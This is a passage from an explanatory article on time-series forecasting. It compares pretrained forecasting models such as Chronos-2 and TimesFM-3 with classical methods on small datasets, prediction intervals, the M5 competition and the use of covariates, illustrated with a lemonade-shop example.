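In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Tan Jerome and Simon (2026) looked for the point at which classical methods overtake pretrained ones. They used 30 datasets and gave the methods between 2% and 100% of the training data. They compared three pretrained models, Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama, with ETS, ARIMA, a naive forecast and XGBoost (boosted trees). None of the pretrained models is among the current leaders.

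The pretrained models won at every amount of data on 16 of the datasets. On six, a classical method was ahead with 5% of the data or less. On the other eight, the lead changed at between 24 and 22,177 observations, and simple features of the data did not predict where.

The researchers found one useful rule. For datasets with fewer than 700 observations and a noticeable season, a pretrained model was the right choice when data were scarce. Ten datasets met these conditions. With less than 20% of the history, the classical methods lost on four and could not be fitted on the other six. With all the data, the pretrained models still won on six of the ten. Fine-tuning the pretrained models rarely helped, and it made forecasts on short series up to 52% worse.

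Hyndman lists needing little computation as an advantage of classical methods. This is true of Theta, which took 9 milliseconds per series of 96 months in tests by Ebrahim and colleagues, but automatic ARIMA took about 2,400 milliseconds on one processor core. TimesFM-3 took 47 milliseconds on a twelve-thread processor and 25 on a consumer graphics card. TimesFM-3's licence may matter more than its speed, because it does not allow commercial use of the released weights.

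### Prediction intervals

A shop deciding how much stock to hold needs a prediction interval as well as a single forecast. These are Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results for 80% intervals, averaged over the seven groups from 2026:

| Method | Share of outcomes inside the 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Theta | 89% |
| Automatic ETS | 88% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 85% |
| TimesFM-3 | 74% |
| Chronos-2 | 72% |
| N-BEATS | 72% |
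| Moirai 2 | 71% |

The pretrained models' intervals were too narrow on average, and the classical models' were too wide. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe this pattern as consistent across every domain, but automatic ARIMA's intervals were too narrow on weather, where they contained only 72% of outcomes, and TimesFM-2.5's were not too narrow on daily page views, where they contained 82%. N-BEATS, which was not pretrained, also produced intervals that were too narrow, so pretraining is not the only cause.

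Coverage alone can be misleading, because a very wide interval will contain almost every outcome. Quantile loss penalises both missed outcomes and unnecessary width, and TimesFM-3 had a lower quantile loss than Theta in all seven groups. Ebrahim and colleagues found similar results on M4, where TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 76.5% of outcomes but its quantile loss was the lowest of the six methods in their main comparison. On their simulated series, its average coverage was 80% to 83%, close to the target, but coverage for individual combinations of process and series length ranged from 58% to 92%.

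A forecaster can use past errors to widen intervals that are too narrow. The shop's owner would need more than this adjustment to get a 95% interval from TimesFM-3, because its outermost quantiles are the 10th and 90th percentiles. Chronos-2's outermost quantiles are the 1st and 99th percentiles.

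## How much does knowledge from outside the series add?

Suppose the lemonade shop plans a half-price offer for its fourth July. Based on the trend and season, it would sell 1,846 bottles, and the offer will add 600. The sales from the past 36 months contain no information about the coming offer, so a method that gets the trend and season exactly right will still forecast 600 bottles too few.

A prior about shape, such as "the pattern repeats every twelve months", helps a forecaster get more out of the past values. Knowing about a planned special offer adds information that the past values don't contain. Because the M3 and M4 competitions gave entrants little more than anonymous numbers, they could test only how much priors about shape help.

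A covariate is an outside series that may help a forecast. Some covariates, such as planned prices and public holidays, have known future values. For others, such as the number of customers in the shop, only past values are known.

### The M5 competition

After M4, Fry and Brundage wrote that forecasters at Google almost never work with a series in isolation, and that outside information is sometimes more useful than the series' own history. The next competition, M5, which ran on Kaggle from March to June 2020, included such information. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the data and results. Walmart provided more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten American stores. Entrants also received each product's department and weekly price, a calendar of holidays and events such as the Super Bowl, and the days on which each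 state allowed food-stamp purchases. The organisers treated the food-stamp days as promotions.

Entrants had to forecast sales for the next 28 days. The organisers scored the forecasts for each product in each store and for eleven levels of grouping, up to Walmart's total sales in the data. They scaled the squared errors by the size of past day-to-day changes and gave more weight to series with higher revenue. The best of their 24 benchmarks was exponential smoothing, fitted separately to each product in each store. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat it.

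| Place | Method | Score | Improvement on exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boosted trees, six models averaged for each series | 0.520 | 22.4% |
| 2 | Boosted trees, adjusted using N-BEATS | 0.528 | 21.3% |
| 3 | 43 LSTM networks, averaged | 0.536 | 20.2% |
| 4 | Boosted trees, one model per store and week ahead | 0.536 | 20.1% |
| 5 | Boosted trees, one model per department | 0.536 | 20.1% |
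| – | Exponential smoothing | 0.671 | – |

Boosted trees need a table with one row per product per day. The columns are features that the entrant builds by hand, such as the price, the weekday, any holiday and the product's recent sales. Such features evidently worked well in LSTMs too. The third-placed team gave its LSTMs about 100 similar features and scored only 3% worse than the winner. Among the top 50 teams, it also had the most accurate forecasts of each product's sales across all stores.

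The runner-up gave the two sources of knowledge to separate models. His trees received calendar and price features but no past sales, while N-BEATS received only past sales and forecast the larger groupings. He then scaled the trees' forecasts to follow the trends in the N-BEATS forecasts. Among the top 50 entries, his ranked first for whole states but 48th for single products in single stores.

The winning margin also depended on how sales were grouped. The winner's error was 53% lower than the benchmark's for total sales, but only 3% lower for single products in single stores, where many days have no sales. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates the gain for a shop manager ordering one product.

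### Features or shared data?

All of the top 50 teams trained across series, and all five winners used outside information, so the ranking can't separate the two. The organisers' benchmarks come closer, because some of them differ mainly in one respect:

| Change to a benchmark | Score before | Score after | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing: allow trend and season | 0.969 | 0.671 | −31% |
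| Exponential smoothing: add events and food-stamp days | 0.720 | 0.679 | −6% |
| ARIMA: add events and food-stamp days | 0.796 | 0.691 | −13% |
| MLP: train on all series together | 0.977 | 0.961 | −2% |
| Random forest: train on all series together | 1.010 | 1.065 | +5% |

For exponential smoothing, a prior about shape helped about five times as much as the outside information. However, the benchmarks used very little of that information. They had no prices, and they forecast only total sales, which the organisers then divided among the products in fixed proportions, so they could not capture how a price cut raises sales of one product. For total sales, where the benchmarks could use the calendar properly, the outside information reduced the error by 26% for exponential smoothing and 39% for ARIMA.

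The test of shared data was also weak because the shared MLP had poor inputs. It trained on just three random two-week windows from each series, without prices or weekdays. Training across series helped it little, and its error was 43% higher than that of the best exponential smoothing benchmark.

The M5 winners probably gained from combining hand-built features with training on many products at once. One product may have had only two or three price cuts in five years, which is too few to estimate their effect, but a model trained on thousands of products can learn how sales usually respond. M5's results therefore support using the two together, but they don't show how much either contributed alone. The top three also averaged several models, and the top four tested their methods on at least four earlier 28-day periods.

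### How a pretrained forecaster uses a covariate

M5 entrants could learn how covariates affected Walmart's sales by training on its sales history, whereas a pretrained forecaster must infer from its input window how an unfamiliar covariate affects an unfamiliar series.

Chronos-2 does this by treating the covariate as another series in the same group. For the lemonade shop, one row would contain monthly sales, with the future left blank. A second row would mark every month, past and future, with a 1 if it has an offer and a 0 if it doesn't. As in TimesFM-3, some layers combine information across the rows. If sales jumped in earlier months marked 1, the model can forecast a jump in the next such month. If the window contains no earlier offer, the model has no data for estimating the effect. Ansari and colleagues replace each text category, such as a type of offer, with a number based on how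 the series behaved when that category applied.

In one retail example from Ansari and colleagues, a shop closed for an extended period. Without covariates, the run of zero sales made the model's prediction intervals much wider. With a column showing when the shop was open, the intervals stayed narrow during the closure and the forecast rose at the reopening. They also tried a permanent promotion, which the shop had never run. The model forecast high sales with much wider intervals, which is sensible given the lack of precedent. These are single examples that the model's designers selected, so the benchmark results are better evidence.

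### Removing the covariates

Of the two main benchmarks, only *fev-bench* systematically includes covariates. It gives each model a skill score, the percentage by which its error is lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. The table below compares the same models' scores with and without covariates, using quantile loss as the error. The last column converts the difference between the two scores into a reduction in the model's own error. The scores for t0-alpha, a smaller relative of t0-beta, come from *$t_0$*.

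| Model | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 42 with covariates | 40.9 | 47.0 | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | the same 42 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 13% |
| t0-alpha | 30 with known future values | 36.7 | 43.0 | 10% |
| t0-alpha | 12 with past values only | 32.9 | 35.6 | 4% |

Several of the benchmark's creators also built Chronos-2, but t0-alpha comes from a different company and gained about as much as Chronos-2 did. TimesFM-3 has the highest skill on the 42 tasks, at 48.2. It leads TimesFM-2.5, which ignores covariates, by 10.8 points on those tasks and by 6.5 points on all 100, so covariates probably explain part of its lead.

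These averages combine very different results. Planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut t0-alpha's error on daily sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain by 43%. On German electricity prices, the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of solar and wind power cut the error by 51%. But on 11 of the 30 tasks with known future values, covariates made the forecasts worse, by as much as 15%. Prices, events and food-stamp days changed the error by less than 2% on weekly and monthly versions of the M5 data. Adding up sales over a week or month may hide the effects of single days, and t0-alpha was also trained on M5 data, which makes this result harder to interpret.

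To check that t0-alpha was using the timing of the covariates, its designers shifted the electricity forecasts out of line with the prices. A 16-hour shift roughly doubled the error, to about the same level as with no covariates.

Weather matters for local electricity demand too. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) removed weather and other covariates from three pretrained models. The average error of TabPFN-TS rose by 21%, from 4.14 to 5.00 kilowatts, and the quantile loss of Chronos-2 rose by 12%.

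A model that does well with covariates on average may still handle simple ones poorly. *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on controlled examples. TabPFN-TS captured the relationships better, especially at short horizons, although Chronos-2 has the higher score on *fev-bench*.

Related series usually add less than a known plan. Forecasting several related series together raised Chronos-2's skill only from 54.4 to 55.0 on the benchmark's 35 multivariate tasks. This makes sense because the future values of related series are also unknown. On 110 components of German consumer prices, however, Chronos-2 was about as accurate as ARIMA and ETS when it forecast each component alone, but beat both when it forecast related components together.

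### Why the month of the year did not help TimesFM-3

The value of a covariate depends on how much it changes the best available forecast. Let $P$ be the past values, $z$ the covariate and $y$ the future value. Knowing $z$ can reduce the expected squared error by at most

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\mathbb E[y\mid P,z]-\mathbb E[y\mid P]\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose the shop's owner tosses a coin to decide whether to run the July offer. Sales will be 2,446 bottles with the offer and 1,846 without it. A forecaster who doesn't know the result does best by forecasting 2,146, which will be wrong by 300 either way. Learning the result reduces the squared error by 300², or 90,000. Learning that the month is July doesn't reduce it if the past values already show where July falls and how it affects sales.

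Some calendar information is only partly available from the series itself. Easter can fall in March one year and April the next, so a fixed twelve-month pattern will put part of Easter's effect in the wrong month. A column marking holidays can correct this, but a column of month numbers can't, because it repeats every year.

When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year, encoded as a sine and a cosine, its error rose in seven of eight simulated cases. The formula gives only the largest possible benefit, and a model that has to estimate an extra column's relationship to the series from a few dozen values can easily add noise instead.

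Redundancy explains only part of this result. The seasonal naive forecast had beaten TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA series at every length, so knowing the twelve-month period was still useful. But the seasonal naive method also has a rule for using the period, which is to copy last year's value. The sine and cosine inputs gave TimesFM-3 the position in the year but no rule for using it, and they were not useful for this process.

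### Is choosing inputs a way of prescribing structure?

Supporters of generic networks can accept all the evidence for covariates without giving up their position. A promotion column shows when an offer runs, but the network learns from data how much sales will rise, whether they will fall afterwards, and how the offer interacts with the weekday. Makridakis and colleagues describe the M5 winners' methods as "unstructured" and point out that the winner was a student with little knowledge of forecasting.

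Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on river flow in 1,582 German catchments, using a score on which 1 is perfect. Its median score was 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 with weather data. Specialised LSTMs, which also received details such as soil type and elevation, scored 0.90. After fine-tuning on the German data, Chronos-2 matched the LSTMs without those details. Choosing the inputs required knowing that rainfall matters, but the network didn't need equations for how rain reaches a river.

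A test on respiratory illness in 31 European countries points to the same conclusion. It compared Chronos-2, which used only past case rates, with a combined forecast from many specialist teams, some of which use equations for how infections spread. Chronos-2 was competitive one week ahead and more accurate at longer horizons. However, most of the forecast dates were before the model's release, so it may have used corrected figures that health agencies had not yet published on those dates.

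The reply is weaker for some of the features in M5. A column of sales from seven days earlier contains no outside information, and an entrant who adds it is assuming a weekly pattern. Training a separate model for each store likewise assumes that products in the same store have something in common.

Pretraining can also build in assumptions about covariates. The pretraining data for t0-alpha includes artificial examples in which outside events cause spikes, closures, lasting changes in level and delayed responses. It also includes decoy covariates with no effect, so that the model could learn to ignore useless columns. A user who adds a promotion column doesn't specify how sales will respond, but the model has already been trained on its designers' examples of how such responses usually look.
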